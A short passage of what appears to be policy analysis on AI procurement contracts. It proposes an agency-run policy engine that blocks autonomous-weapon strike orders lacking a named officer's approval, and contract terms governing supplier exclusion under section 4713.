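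The agency should not rely on the yearly report in the seventh row to prevent misuse, because the report comes after the event. If both sides want a use to be impossible, the agency can run its own policy engine that blocks it. For autonomous weapons, the engine would block a strike order unless the record contained a named officer's approval of that target. The rule would apply at any hour, and the supplier would have no veto because the agency would control the software.

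A contract cannot take away the Secretary's power under section 4713, but it can require the agency to give written reasons and meet the supplier before using that power, except in an emergency. It can also state that public comment on AI policy is not a breach. If the agency then excluded the supplier the day after the supplier gave a critical interview, a court would have a much clearer record for judging why.
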